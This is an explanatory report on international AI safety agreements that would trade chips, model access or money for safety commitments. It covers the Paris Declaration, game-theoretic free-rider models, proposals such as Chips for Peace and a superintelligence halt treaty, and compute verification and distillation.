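# Technology-sharing agreements and international AI safety regimes

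## What is a technology-sharing agreement, and what does a safety-only regime lack?

In a technology-sharing agreement, one side supplies technology, or access to it, and the other accepts limits or safety duties in return. The best-known example is the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which promised help with civilian nuclear technology to states that renounced nuclear weapons. Researchers have proposed similar bargains for advanced AI, in which the reward might be AI chips, technical know-how or the use of powerful models. The alternative is a safety-only regime, an international arrangement that asks for testing, reporting or restraint and offers no technology in exchange. The Paris Declaration on AI safety and security, from November 2026, is a recent example.

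### The Paris Declaration

Governments and AI companies signed the declaration on 9 November 2026, at a meeting that President Emmanuel Macron of France hosted. It also goes by the name of the Paris Call, after the version on the French presidency's website, the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026). The first list of signatories, in the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026), had six governments, ten companies and four civil-society groups. A day later the Dutch copy, Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), had nine governments: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. The companies on the Dutch list were Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and Synthesia. (Sakana AI was on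 the first list and is missing from this one.)

The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the discussions, but the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign the Paris Call, according to *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026). Dozens of countries had signed a separate statement on "inclusive and sustainable" AI at a Paris summit in February 2025. China backed that statement, while the United States and the United Kingdom declined to sign (DW, 2025).

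The 2026 signatories made commitments on evaluation, accountability and incident reporting. On evaluation, they agreed to build a common framework for testing frontier models (the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time). The tests will focus on misuse in cyberattacks and in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and on the risk that people lose control of a model. The signatories will publish their non-sensitive findings in a standard format and set up a public repository, which could hold testing tools, stress-test results and protocols for red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave).

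On accountability, they promised to comply with safety standards that national authorities set or recognise, with independent evaluation. Developers agreed to disclose the capabilities and known risks of their models, and to build in ways to shut a model down, including during training and internal use. Governments accepted that the law should make clear who is responsible for large-scale damage, including damage that crosses a border, and promised confidential channels for whistleblowers.

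The wording on incidents is softer. The signatories "recognize the value" of classifying incidents the same way, sharing timely news of serious ones, and "exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help".

These are real commitments, especially those on shutdown and disclosure, but the signatories set no shared limit on acceptable risk. CeSIA, a French AI safety group, complained that the declaration lacks teeth, as Stanciuc reported. Verification, the means by which parties to an agreement check that the others are keeping it, is missing from the list of urgent priorities in the Canadian copy but appears in the French and Dutch ones. Even the longer wording provides no inspectors and no procedure for checking a government's conduct.

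No clause in the declaration obliges anyone to supply signatories with chips, models or money. Its opening sentence refers to AI that is "widely available to all", and another sentence allows for "clear incentives" to put safety first but does not name any. The repository would share evaluation tools publicly, so a government that refused to sign could use them as freely as one that signed.

### The participation problem

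A state that holds back a risky AI system bears all the disadvantages of doing so, while everyone benefits from the lower risk, including states that did nothing.

To illustrate the difficulty with invented numbers, suppose ten states run AI programmes of the same size. A state that holds back loses 5 units through delayed products and lost ground, but it also makes a worldwide disaster less likely, which is worth 1 unit to each of the ten states, including itself. If all ten hold back, each loses 5 and gains 10, for a net gain of 5. But a state that carries on while the other nine hold back gains 9 and loses nothing. A state that holds back alone loses 5 and gains 1. Whatever the others do, a state ends up 4 units worse off by holding back than by carrying on. If all ten governments reason this way, none holds back, and each ends up with zero instead of the 5 it could have gained.

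Economists call the lower risk a public good because no one can be excluded from it and one country's benefit doesn't reduce what is left for others. Public goods tend to attract free-riders, and in *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues expect both companies and states to free-ride. A company pays for its own safety work but cannot capture most of the benefit. A state may fear that a rival will spend less on safety and put the savings into offensive capability. This creates a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side's best move leads to a result that both dislike.

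Rivalry can make a state lose much more by restraint than the fixed 5 units in the example. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) models a race for a dangerous military technology in which every state trades safety against performance and a disaster would harm all of them. In the model, races are usually more dangerous when a small lead greatly increases the chance of winning. A government that believes it is in such a race will want much more than a share of the common safety benefit before it slows down.

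Now add a benefit that only members receive, worth 6 units to a state that holds back.

| What the state does | Nine others hold back | No others hold back |
|---|---|---|
| Carries on | 9 | 0 |
| Holds back, with no reward | 5 | −4 |
| Holds back and receives the members' benefit | 11 | 2 |

Joining is now the better choice in both columns. The benefit only has to exceed 4, which is the cost of restraint minus the state's own share of the gain.

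The calculation changes again if a member can cheat. A state that takes the benefit and secretly carries on while the others hold back ends with 15, against 11 for an honest member. If the group withdraws the benefit from any cheat it catches, honesty is the better choice only when the probability of being caught, multiplied by the value of the benefit, exceeds 4. For a benefit of 6, inspectors would have to catch more than two cheats in three; if they catch only half, the benefit must be worth more than 8. A larger benefit can therefore partly make up for weak inspection, but only if the group can withdraw it. A rival supplier also weakens the bargain. If a state can get half the same technology elsewhere without conditions, membership adds only 3, and the state is better off outside.

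Someone also has to provide the reward. In the example, a leading state gains 1 unit from each additional state that holds back, so on safety grounds alone it would give up at most 1 unit to bring that state in. The bargain works only if the technology is worth far more to the recipient than the provider loses by sharing it.

Real states differ in size, which can help or hinder safety. Blomquist and colleagues point out that a powerful state may gain so much from safety that it will provide it whatever the others do, for instance by enforcing standards that also suit its own interests. In the example, its own share of the gain would be greater than 5, so it would need no reward. Blomquist and colleagues add that great powers acting separately may still fuel a race. The number of states needed also depends on the kind of safety work. One country's breakthrough in proving that software behaves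 as intended could serve everybody, so a single willing state may be enough. One state may not be enough for basic monitoring, because unsafe development in any country can endanger all of them, and that country may be the one that stays out.

The list of signatories in Paris fits the incentives. Sierra Leone and Bahrain gave up little by signing, since neither has a frontier developer, and the two states with the most to give up did not sign. This is weak evidence, though, because governments refuse to sign things for many reasons, and the American objection has been to regulation itself. At the February 2025 summit, Vice-President JD Vance warned that too much of it could "kill a transformative industry just as it's taking off", according to the BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*. An offer of chips would not answer that objection, and American companies already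 design the leading ones. A leading country could hope to gain customers or restraint by others from a sharing agreement.

### Safety knowledge, capability and aid

People who call for "sharing AI" may have quite different things in mind.

Sharing safety knowledge means sharing methods for making AI systems safe and for checking whether they are. Blomquist and colleagues list examples that can be shared without making anyone's models more capable: tools that detect harmful output, testing protocols, incident response plans, shutdown mechanisms and access controls. The Paris repository belongs in this category. Such knowledge makes a poor reward because the giver has no good reason to withdraw it. If a state breaks its promises and builds a dangerous model, other states will want it to have the best tests and the most reliable shutdown mechanism available.

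Sharing capability means giving another state more power to build or use AI, mainly by sharing compute and model weights. Compute is the processing power, supplied by AI chips, that developers need to train and run models. Model weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone with a copy can run and alter it. States can withhold both, and many already do through export controls, which are government limits on sending goods, software or knowledge to foreign countries or nationals. Access to compute and weights can therefore be a benefit for members only. Both are also dual-use, meaning they have civilian and military applications, so a leader in AI hesitates to share them.

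Safety and capability are hard to separate. Research on getting models to do what their designers intend often requires an advanced understanding of AI, and work that makes a system more reliable also makes it more useful. Blomquist and colleagues call this the "safety-capability paradox". Better tools for seeing how a model works, for example, could improve oversight but also help someone build a more capable and riskier application. They also warn of "safety-washing", where a developer describes a capability advance as a safety advance. A government could do the same in a negotiation by asking for safety assistance when it wants know-how.

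Unconditional aid is a third category. A rich state might send chips to a poorer one, or train its engineers, regardless of what the recipient does about safety. Benefit sharing, a common phrase in this field, covers both aid and bargains: it means any deliberate effort to widen international access to AI's benefits, with or without conditions. Aid may do a great deal of good, but it would add the same amount to every row in the table above and so leave the choice unchanged. Only conditionality, which makes the benefit depend on the recipient keeping a stated commitment, changes how the options compare.

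There is also a fairness case for sharing, separate from its use in bargaining. As Blomquist and colleagues note, developing countries may worry that safety requirements will slow their access to AI and the growth it could bring. They had a similar worry about emissions limits, which the UN climate convention addressed with the principle of "common but differentiated responsibilities". A government that remembers this may see a reward for compliance as a fair return for a burden it did not create, or it may equally see rich states as attaching conditions to something they ought to provide anyway.

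### Sharing as a complement to safety rules

Sharing complements safety rules when states add it and keep the rules in force. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviews the proposals made since 2023 and treats risk reduction as the main reason for an agreement and incentives as a way to attract signatories. The paper's own draft treaty would put heavy oversight on any model trained with more than a set amount of compute. Public institutes would audit the model, and states would have to halt its development if the institutes judged the risk unacceptable. A shipment of chips would not replace these limits and audits, and without them it would be an ordinary sale or gift.

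The review lists several incentives. States could pool money and talent in a joint research laboratory. They could distribute AI resources to countries behind the frontier, which might also suit leading countries that want a larger market. Or they could restrict trade in AI products with any state that fails to meet the agreed standards. Trade restrictions penalize states for staying out rather than rewarding them for joining, as chips do, but in both cases membership has to be worth more to a state than what it gives up by accepting the restraint.

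A technology-sharing agreement needs verification, because the group cannot withdraw benefits from a member unless it knows that member is cheating. Compute can be monitored to some extent because chips are physical objects from a concentrated supply chain. Scholefield and colleagues describe several methods. For example, chip makers could report their sales, and cloud companies could report how much computing power each customer uses. Satellites and infrared cameras could look for undeclared data centres, and inspectors could visit the known ones. Devices inside chips might also reveal where the chips are or whether someone has linked them together without permission, though engineers still have to show that these devices would work.

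A badly chosen reward for joining an agreement can undo what its rules achieve. If a state receives chips for joining, it can use them to train stronger models, and the added danger could outweigh its promise of restraint. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) avoids this problem in its model of a technology race, where the laggard agrees not to pursue one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. That separation is hard to make with AI, because the same chips can train a model for hospitals and a model for cyberattacks, and a general-purpose model may be capable of both.

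## What agreements have been proposed for AI?

Since 2023, researchers have proposed several agreements that would reward states for accepting AI safety rules. The proposals differ on who provides the rewards, what the rewards are, what recipients must do in return, who verifies compliance, what happens to members that violate the agreement, and whether to start without China.

### Chips and models for states that regulate

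In his "Atoms for Peace" speech of December 1953, President Dwight Eisenhower offered to spread the peaceful uses of nuclear energy while controlling its dangers. *Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe, 2024) adapts the name for an AI agreement that the United States and its democratic allies would start and most other states could join. Members would commit to regulating frontier AI at home, sharing the benefits of safe systems, and stopping non-members from undercutting the first two commitments.

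Under the domestic rules, members would test frontier models for dangerous capabilities before release, and the agreement would cover only models that have them. Governments would identify frontier developers by monitoring the companies that run the most compute.

The states that stand to gain most from frontier AI would have to pay into programmes for other members, especially poorer ones. O'Keefe, who used to work at OpenAI, suggests letting each recipient choose from cheaper access to models already in use, help in adapting them to local needs, computing capacity reserved for running them, training, and cash. Recipients would also help write the terms from the beginning. One reason to be generous is that China may offer technology with fewer conditions, which would give recipients an alternative if they refused the bargain.

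A central organisation would set the standards, and each member would write them into its own law. The organisation's experts would carry out inspections, members would assess one another, and the most powerful members would also use their intelligence services, police and diplomats. A state that failed to comply would risk expulsion, which would cut it off from frontier hardware and software.

The commitments are meant to support one another. Sharing compensates members for the cost of regulation, and export controls keep outsiders from building what members have agreed to restrict. The threat of expulsion depends on the allies' control of the chip supply. According to O'Keefe, they accounted for more than 90% of the value of the AI chip supply chain in 2024. A single Taiwanese company, TSMC, made about 90% of advanced AI chips.

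Expelling a state stops future deliveries, but O'Keefe warns that a state might break the agreement and keep the chips and model weights it had already received. This may be why the menu leans towards services, which a provider can stop. The domestic rules also have a gap. O'Keefe thinks the scheme works best if private companies do most frontier development, because governments may be reluctant to restrain their own projects, or companies they see as national champions.

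Haydn Belfield, a Cambridge researcher, proposes dividing similar work between two institutions in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2024). The first, an International AI Agency, would set standards, monitor whether states meet them, and promote access to AI. Its model is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear sites and promotes nuclear technology. The second, a Secure Chips Agreement, would add a penalty by barring its members from exporting large quantities of the most advanced AI chips to any state that the agency had not found compliant.

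Within each country, a company planning a frontier training run would notify its government, submit a risk assessment and open its data centres to auditors. If it refused, the government could stop it from accumulating the chips it needed. The Secure Chips Agreement would similarly use access to chips to make governments comply.

The main reward here is permission to buy chips, which is much cheaper to provide than the benefits O'Keefe proposes. Exporters earn money on each sale, but each sale also adds to the computing power that inspectors must watch. Belfield's agency would also offer some direct help with skills, computing infrastructure and joint projects for the public good.

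Withholding chips could be effective because they go out of date quickly. A state that stockpiled them would fall behind within a few years, so it would need to stay in good standing to keep buying. Chips also have few suppliers. Belfield notes that many steps in the AI chip supply chain have between one and three companies, while each item on the international list of dual-use nuclear goods has between 6 and 59 manufacturers. A registry of chip sales could begin with reports from six companies: Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta.

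The agency's staff would first compare what companies published with what they had promised, then test ways to monitor chips remotely without revealing what the chips were computing. Inspectors would enter data centres only at a late stage. If a state failed to comply, exports to it would stop, but could resume once it complied.

Belfield acknowledges several objections. A ban gives states a reason to smuggle chips, to make do with fewer of them or to build their own chip industry. It also divides the world into states that may have a powerful technology and states that may not, a common complaint about the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Large importers such as Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates could resent it.

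China might see the agreement as one more hostile act. Belfield replies that the existing export controls cut China off, whereas a Secure Chips Agreement would at least offer it a way to regain access. That reply is weaker than it looks because access would depend on the International AI Agency, which Belfield thinks would more likely consist of American allies without China, partly because of fears of espionage.

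Both schemes also assume that frontier AI needs huge numbers of advanced chips. If better algorithms, or training spread over many small sites, made this less true, the suppliers would lose much of their leverage. Belfield accepts that the case for all the proposed institutions would then be far weaker.

### Building the models together

States could also build frontier models jointly and share the results. Belfield proposes a partnership between the United States, its allies and the leading AI and chip companies. The partners would pool money, buy the next generation of chips, build a computing cluster in the United States and train frontier models there. Belfield expected in 2024 that clusters of the size possible by 2030 would cost hundreds of billions of dollars, which is one reason to share the expense.

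Partners could use the finished models in two ways. With hosted access, a model stays on its owner's computers, and the owner can monitor or end partners' use of it. Alternatively, the project could send the weights to a licensed company or public body in each country, which would adapt the model and offer it to local users. Monitors, perhaps from the International AI Agency, would then have to make sure that nobody copied the weights or retrained the model for dangerous uses.

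In return, allies would contribute money, chips, researchers or electricity, and accept strict security. Belfield compares this to the programme that built the F-35 fighter jet, which has three tiers of partner countries based on how much they pay, how much technology they receive and how early they get access. The United States would probably make the final decisions after consulting the others, and a dissatisfied ally could withdraw. Belfield does not propose a penalty for partners that break the rules.

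Allies would have some bargaining power. If the United States left them out, they could combine the chip industries of the Netherlands and East Asia, British and Canadian researchers, and cheap electricity from Canada, France and Scandinavia. But Belfield doubts this threat would be very credible, because the East Asian allies depend on American military protection.

The partnership could eventually absorb its private competitors. Chip makers would sell their best chips to it first, and perhaps to nobody else for a time, so companies would have to join or settle for smaller models. This would make common safety tests easier to impose but would also concentrate power. Belfield describes a possible move from about four frontier projects to one, and says it would need strong oversight by legislatures and courts.

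The Frontier AI Collaborative, one of four institutions outlined in *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023), would develop cutting-edge AI and distribute it widely. Some of its systems might be designed for communities that the market serves badly. Besides access to a model, these communities would need internet connections, computing power, training and local companies that can put AI to use. The Collaborative would have to deliver all this without spreading dangerous uses of the same technology.

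*International Institutions for Advanced AI* suggests, speculatively, that this kind of sharing could also encourage states to accept safety rules. A separate Advanced AI Governance Organization would set standards and possibly monitor compliance, but it could struggle to persuade states to take part. A bargain would have to link the two bodies, so that a state that failed the organisation's checks would lose access to the Collaborative's models.

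Joint ownership would go further than joint access. Belfield cites Intelsat, a satellite communications consortium that began as a collaboration between the United States and other countries, as one precedent for sharing a technology with both civilian and military uses. In a similar AI consortium, members would own part of the project instead of receiving a service from it. They would have more reason to trust that their access would last, but it would also be harder for them to shut out a member that cheated.

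Voting rules would be difficult to agree on. Members could require consensus, give each state one vote, or give extra votes for financial contributions, as the International Monetary Fund does, which is closest to shareholding. Belfield thinks any of these could lead to deadlock or leave the United States outvoted, so he expects it to prefer a project in which allies have access but no formal say. A true consortium would require the leading state to give up some control as well as some technology.

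### Sharing for fairness and for influence

*AI Benefit-Sharing Framework* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, December 2025), published by the AI Governance Initiative at Oxford, begins with the concern that AI development may leave billions of people behind, especially outside rich countries. The framework has three pillars: redistributing economic gains, transferring technology and building skills, and preventing the spread of dangerous capabilities. It also covers what recipient states need before they can use AI.

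These pillars overlap with the commitments in Chips for Peace, but the reasons for sharing benefits differ. In Chips for Peace, benefits partly compensate states for the burden of regulation, whereas Adan and colleagues define benefit sharing as fair distribution and access "under conditions of safety". The difference would matter if a state broke the agreement and lost access to AI. A government that saw access as compensation would have little reason to complain, but one that saw it as its fair share would be more likely to consider the cut-off unjust, and other poor states might agree.

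A leading state may share AI for less generous reasons. *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, from the research organisation GovAI, lists gaining market share from China, building support for an American approach to AI, and making benefits conditional on common governance rules. Sharing AI to obtain particular commitments from others is called strategic benefit sharing.

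Such deals can be made without a large treaty. The United States could let an ally use an unreleased model under monitoring, for example, and the ally could promise to stop the spread of AI-enabled weapons from its territory. Taiwan could receive money and protection in exchange for a secure supply of chips. A rival might receive specialised defensive systems if it ended certain high-risk projects and stopped trying to steal American model weights. The United States might also use these deals to protect its lead, hoping that a more secure lead would leave time for safety work.

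Countries would expect much more in return for larger concessions. A country might adopt testing standards in exchange for model access and training, but to give up its own frontier programme, it would probably want a share of power, such as a say in how the United States uses its most advanced models.

The rival would also worry that the country sharing its technology could break its promise. If that country gained an overwhelming lead through AI, it might be able to stop sharing without suffering any consequences. Small, reversible steps would help at first, because the rival could pause its programme without dismantling it and restart if the benefits failed to arrive. That protection weakens as the gap widens, because a restarted programme may be too far behind to matter.

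### A halt, with monitored chips as the reward

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute propose that states stop making general-purpose AI more capable until they can do so safely, which may take decades. They believe that superintelligence, which they define as AI that is substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, could cause human extinction.

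Their draft treaty would ban training runs that use more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations. The Chinese model DeepSeek-V3, which was near the state of the art in August 2025, took about three times as many. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations would need advance approval. Owners of more than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, or the equivalent, would have to keep them in declared and monitored facilities. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. States would also restrict research that could make general-purpose AI more capable or cheaper to train.

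Members would get little that they did not already have. They could go on using existing models, developing specialised systems for medicine and other fields, and making and owning chips under supervision. The treaty's technical body would normally approve sales of AI chips between members and refuse sales to outsiders. Members would find chipmaking equipment harder to buy than chips, because a country could use it to keep making chips for years after leaving the treaty.

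No article in the draft obliges members to give each other chips, money or models. States would gain access to a model trained elsewhere only if its owner agreed. The closest the draft comes to promising sharing is a hypothetical timetable in an appendix, which includes pooled resources for countries that do without fully independent AI programmes. The draft is therefore close to a safety-only regime, with the important difference that only members have the right to hold and buy large numbers of AI chips.

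China could gain more from this than other members. American export controls have limited its purchases of advanced chips since 2022, and as a founding member it would benefit from the presumption in favour of chip sales. But the United States could refuse to sell, since the draft permits trade without requiring it.

The checks would be much stricter than in the other proposals. Inspectors representing the United States and China would both have to give written, on-the-spot approval for every training run in the monitored range. Each country would also run its own verification effort. If the two countries agreed that a site looked suspicious, the host state would have 24 hours to let inspectors in.

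A state that broke the rules could face closer monitoring, the loss of its chips or economic sanctions. As a last resort, other members could sabotage or bomb the facilities involved, and they could do the same to states that had never joined. Members could make and possess chips without provoking such a response, which Scher and colleagues count as an incentive to join, though it is equally a threat to states that stay out.

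A state that wanted to leave would also have to give twelve months' notice and, during that time, hand over or disable its large chip clusters and chip-making equipment. In principle, this solves the problem O'Keefe raises, of a member leaving and keeping what it gained. But a determined state might refuse to comply, and Scher and colleagues acknowledge that sanctions did not stop North Korea's nuclear programme after it left the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

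The draft offers so little because Scher and colleagues expect frightened governments to want a halt for its own sake, like the powerful state in the earlier ten-state example that needed no reward. The argument holds if governments become that frightened. Scher and colleagues concede that in mid-2025 neither the US nor the Chinese government was worried enough, and they suggest that security guarantees, access to AI infrastructure or sanctions could help bring in reluctant states.

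### Allies first, or rivals from the start?

| Proposal | Who gives | What members receive | What members promise | Who checks | What follows a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips for Peace | States that gain most from AI | Model access, computing capacity, training or cash | Safety laws, benefit sharing and export controls | A central body, other members and national agencies | Expulsion and loss of frontier technology |
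| International AI Agency and Secure Chips Agreement | Chip-exporting states | Permission to import advanced chips; some technical help | Approved safety rules and chip tracking | The agency | No advanced chips until the state complies |
| Allied partnership | The United States, allies and companies | Use of jointly built models | Money or resources, and strict security | The partnership, perhaps with the agency | No set penalty |
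| Draft superintelligence agreement | No designated giver | Use of existing AI; trade in monitored chips | Limits on training and research | A technical body, the United States and China | Sanctions, loss of chips or, at the extreme, force |

The sharpest disagreement is about China. O'Keefe and Belfield would begin with allies, who control the chip supply and already cooperate on export controls. A small group with similar interests can agree more easily and admit others on its own terms, with less risk of giving secrets to a rival. To protect those secrets, Belfield would keep adversaries out of the joint project, but would show them some test results, and perhaps allow inspections, to reassure them that it was peaceful.

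Scher and colleagues propose a treaty led by the United States and China from the start. They estimated in 2025 that if the United States paused alone, a Chinese company would catch up in around six months. A joint pause would last longer, but others could overtake both countries within a couple of years, so the treaty would eventually have to cover everyone. The two countries could build up to the treaty with emergency hotlines, confidential reports on their most important systems and advance notice of large training runs.

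Whether an allied coalition is the better choice depends on the main danger. Such a coalition has power over countries that must import their chips and could probably spread safety standards among them, but it has much less power over a rival that can make its own. If the main danger is a race between the two leading states, a coalition that excludes one of them cannot end the race and may give the excluded state another reason to speed up.

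Smaller countries may dislike both approaches. The United States would dominate the allied project, and the draft treaty's governing council would initially have two members. Tech Policy Press' *The Politics of AI Benefit Sharing* calls for forms of access that do not rely too heavily on either power. Of the plans in the table, Chips for Peace comes closest to providing this, because recipients would help shape the terms.

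O'Keefe leaves open whether non-democracies could join, and concedes that China would seriously weaken the scheme if it built an independent chip industry and remained outside. In 2024 Belfield thought such an industry was years, if not decades, away. The allies' best offer to China is access to chips, which loses value as China learns to make its own, so a coalition that plans to admit China eventually may have little left to offer if it waits too long.

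## What could be shared, and could it be taken back?

A reward helps to enforce an agreement only if the supplier can withdraw it from a state that breaks its promises. Suppliers can withdraw some kinds of AI technology within minutes but cannot withdraw others at all. GovAI's report on benefit sharing, by Claire Dennis and colleagues, divides the possible benefits into three groups: resources for developing AI, access to finished AI systems, and a share of the money AI earns.

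### Resources for developing AI

The resources that could be shared include computing power, skilled people, data and training methods. A state that imports AI chips can train new models, adapt existing ones or run them for its own population. It can also use the chips for weapons research or surveillance, or pass them on to others.

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares the checks in eight proposed agreements. Seven would keep a register of where chips are, and seven would send inspectors to data centres. Some would add tamper-proof cameras or rerun part of a declared computing job to see whether the results match.

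A supplier can refuse to deliver more chips, but those already delivered will keep working. Four of the eight proposals include kill switches. Three include offline licensing, in which a chip's built-in software stops working unless the supplier renews a licence. GovAI cautions that controls inside chips need much more research. Koopmanschap and Barten think cutting the power to a whole site would be a reliable last resort if all the chips were in monitored buildings. When the chips are abroad, though, the host government controls those buildings and could shut the inspectors out.

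A supplier could rent foreign customers time on chips in its own data centres instead of shipping the chips. It could check who the customers are, classify their computing jobs to look for risky training runs, and end the service at any time. But customers can download the models they train, so ending the service would only prevent further training. Without a rule limiting their access, states outside the agreement could also rent computing power that they were unable to buy. Of the eight proposals, only the draft superintelligence treaty from Scher and colleagues would restrict non-members' use of cloud computing.

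Training methods are much harder to control, because a supplier cannot make engineers forget a method or easily find out where they are using it. A company could share its code, the design of its model or its procedures for fine-tuning (further training for particular tasks). These would help the recipient build better models, or build them with less compute. But as GovAI points out, they are worth little without enough chips, data and skilled staff.

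Better methods also weaken controls on chips. If a new method cuts the compute needed for a model to a tenth, a hidden site with 1,000 chips can do what used to take 10,000. The draft superintelligence treaty tries to prevent this partly by limiting monitored training runs to techniques on an approved list.

A supplier also cannot take back what it teaches foreign engineers, although the recipient state may lose the benefit if they emigrate. In 2022, reportedly only a fifth of the AI researchers trained in India stayed there.

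Safety know-how fits best among these resources, although GovAI's classification does not list it separately. Recipients can use it to test models, detect misuse and respond to accidents. The supplier cannot take it back and would seldom want to. Sharing such knowledge even with rivals has a precedent, since the United States gives other governments, including China's, satellite-tracking data to prevent collisions in orbit. Some safety knowledge is more sensitive, because a company that explains exactly how it detects misuse also helps people avoid detection.

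### Access to finished systems

With hosted access, people use a model through an app or connect their own software to it. A country can build a translation service or a tool for farmers this way without paying to train a model. Users might also try to get help with hacking or weapons research, or train a rival model on the answers (distillation). The supplier can refuse dangerous requests, limit each customer's use and look for suspicious patterns.

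It can also cut customers off quickly. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026 and suspended foreign access three days later (Willison, 2026).

A recipient that has the model weights and the necessary chips can run the model on its own computers, adapt it to local languages and remove its safeguards, all in private and without anyone's permission.

The owner can revoke hosted access by refusing further requests, since every request goes to the owner's computers. Weights are a file, so recalling them would mean finding and deleting every copy, including copies on computers that never connect to the internet. This is hopeless for an open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download. According to GovAI, people had downloaded such models hundreds of millions of times in more than 150 countries by early 2025. The owner could change the licence to forbid further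 use, but that would stop only people willing to obey it.

If a supplier gives model weights in confidence to one licensed body in each country, as Belfield suggests, it knows who has them and can send inspectors. But after a breach, it would still have to trust the holder to delete the weights. It could withhold newer models, which would be a significant penalty while models are improving quickly, but this wouldn't prevent harm that the old model can already do.

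### A share of the money

AI companies could give away part of their profits, or governments could tax the companies and increase foreign aid. An international fund could also buy shares in AI companies and distribute the dividends. Recipients could spend the money on AI or on something they need more.

Sharing cash is indirectly dangerous because a government can use it to buy chips or to free up its own money for weapons research. Auditors can follow some of the spending. After a breach, the supplier can cancel future payments, but it will struggle to recover what the recipient has already spent.

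| What is shared | What the recipient can do | Main danger | How the supplier can monitor use | Can the supplier withdraw it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips shipped abroad | Train and run any model | Dangerous models; resale | Registers, inspections and cameras | Only future deliveries, unless built-in locks work |
| Remote compute | Train and run models on rented chips | Dangerous models that the customer keeps | Identity checks; classifying computing jobs | Yes, but not models already trained |
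| Hosted access | Use a finished model | Misuse; distillation | Records of accounts and requests | Yes, but not answers already given |
| Model weights | Run, copy and alter a model | Removal of safeguards; further copying | Inspecting known holders; no way once published | No |
| Training methods | Build better models, or use less compute | Weaker controls on chips | Hardly at all | No |
| Safety know-how | Test models and respond to accidents | Help in evading checks | Little need to | No, and little reason to |
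| Money | Buy AI or anything else | Indirect funding of dangerous work | Audits | Only future payments |

### How capability leaks through hosted access

To distil a model, a developer sends it many questions, collects the answers, and trains another model to give similar ones. The second model learns some of the first model's skills, even though the developer never sees that first model's weights. Answers that include step-by-step reasoning are especially useful, because the second model can learn the steps as well as the conclusion.

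In September 2026 three US agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, accused six Chinese companies of distilling American models on an industrial scale. Their advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns...* (2026), names DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. It alleges that since at least late 2024 the companies have extracted billions of tokens (the fragments of text that models read and write) from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok. The agencies think the Chinese government probably knew.

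American companies had tried to prevent this with regional blocks and terms of use. According to the agencies, the Chinese developers got around the blocks through resellers called "transfer stations", shared premium subscriptions among teams, and switched automatically to another route when a company blocked one. The agencies also allege that Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train its Kimi K3 model. Anthropic released Fable 5 in June, so if the allegation is true, some of the model's capability leaked within three months.

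*China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals...* (Reuters, November 2026) reported that Chinese officials had already defended distillation as a standard technique in talks that July. The American agencies also call it legitimate and useful in AI research. Distillation is not in itself illegal, but OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use it to build competing models.

Sources also disagree about how much distillation has helped. The agencies call it the core of the six companies' strategy, and an unnamed US official said Washington sees it as the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Reuters reported that two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. Outsiders can't easily separate the effect of distillation from that of a developer's own data, chips and engineers.

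Some details in the advisory are doubtful. It says DeepSeek copied models between late 2024 and mid-2025, but the list of copied models includes GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out in August and September 2025. The mistake may be only in the dates, and it does not affect the allegations against the other companies.

If the agencies are broadly right, hosted access can be only partly revoked, because a supplier can stop providing answers but cannot recover those it has already given. A member of a technology-sharing agreement could also pass answers on to a state outside it, giving that state a benefit meant for members.

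The agencies advise American companies to look for unusual patterns of use, such as new accounts that immediately reach their limits, and to share what they find. They also recommend subtly altering the answers given to suspected distillers. This would be awkward in a treaty, because members could reasonably wonder whether their own hospitals were getting worse answers. Identity checks and published limits on use would be easier to justify to members.

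### Are chips a natural control point?

Many proposals would control AI through chips, and there is good evidence that this could work for new chips. Koopmanschap and Barten note that one company, ASML, makes all the extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest circuits. Only three companies make the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need. Inspectors could therefore track new chips from the factory to the data centre, and this would still work if dangerous models came to need fewer chips.

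Existing chips are harder to find. Koopmanschap and Barten report that the research group Epoch AI estimated there were 20.2 million frontier AI chips in the world and could trace 15.7 million of them to their corporate owners. It had matched only 15% of the total to specific buildings. Epoch was using public information to look for large sites, so a government with spies and inspectors should do better. But satellites become unreliable for finding data centres below about 10 megawatts, enough to power roughly 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips.

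An H100 can perform about 989 trillion operations a second, according to the definition in the draft superintelligence treaty. At 40% of that speed, a site with 10,000 H100s would complete 10²⁶ operations in about 290 days, 10²⁵ in 29 days and 10²⁴ in three days. Satellite surveillance therefore offers some protection against a secret training run of 10²⁶ operations, but very little against one of 10²⁴.

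In 2024 Belfield described 10²⁶ operations as the emerging standard threshold for giving a model extra scrutiny. Regulating models by what they can do would be more direct, but governments often learn this only after training, so they use compute as a rough substitute. Regulators intended to raise the threshold over time so that it applied only to a few frontier models.

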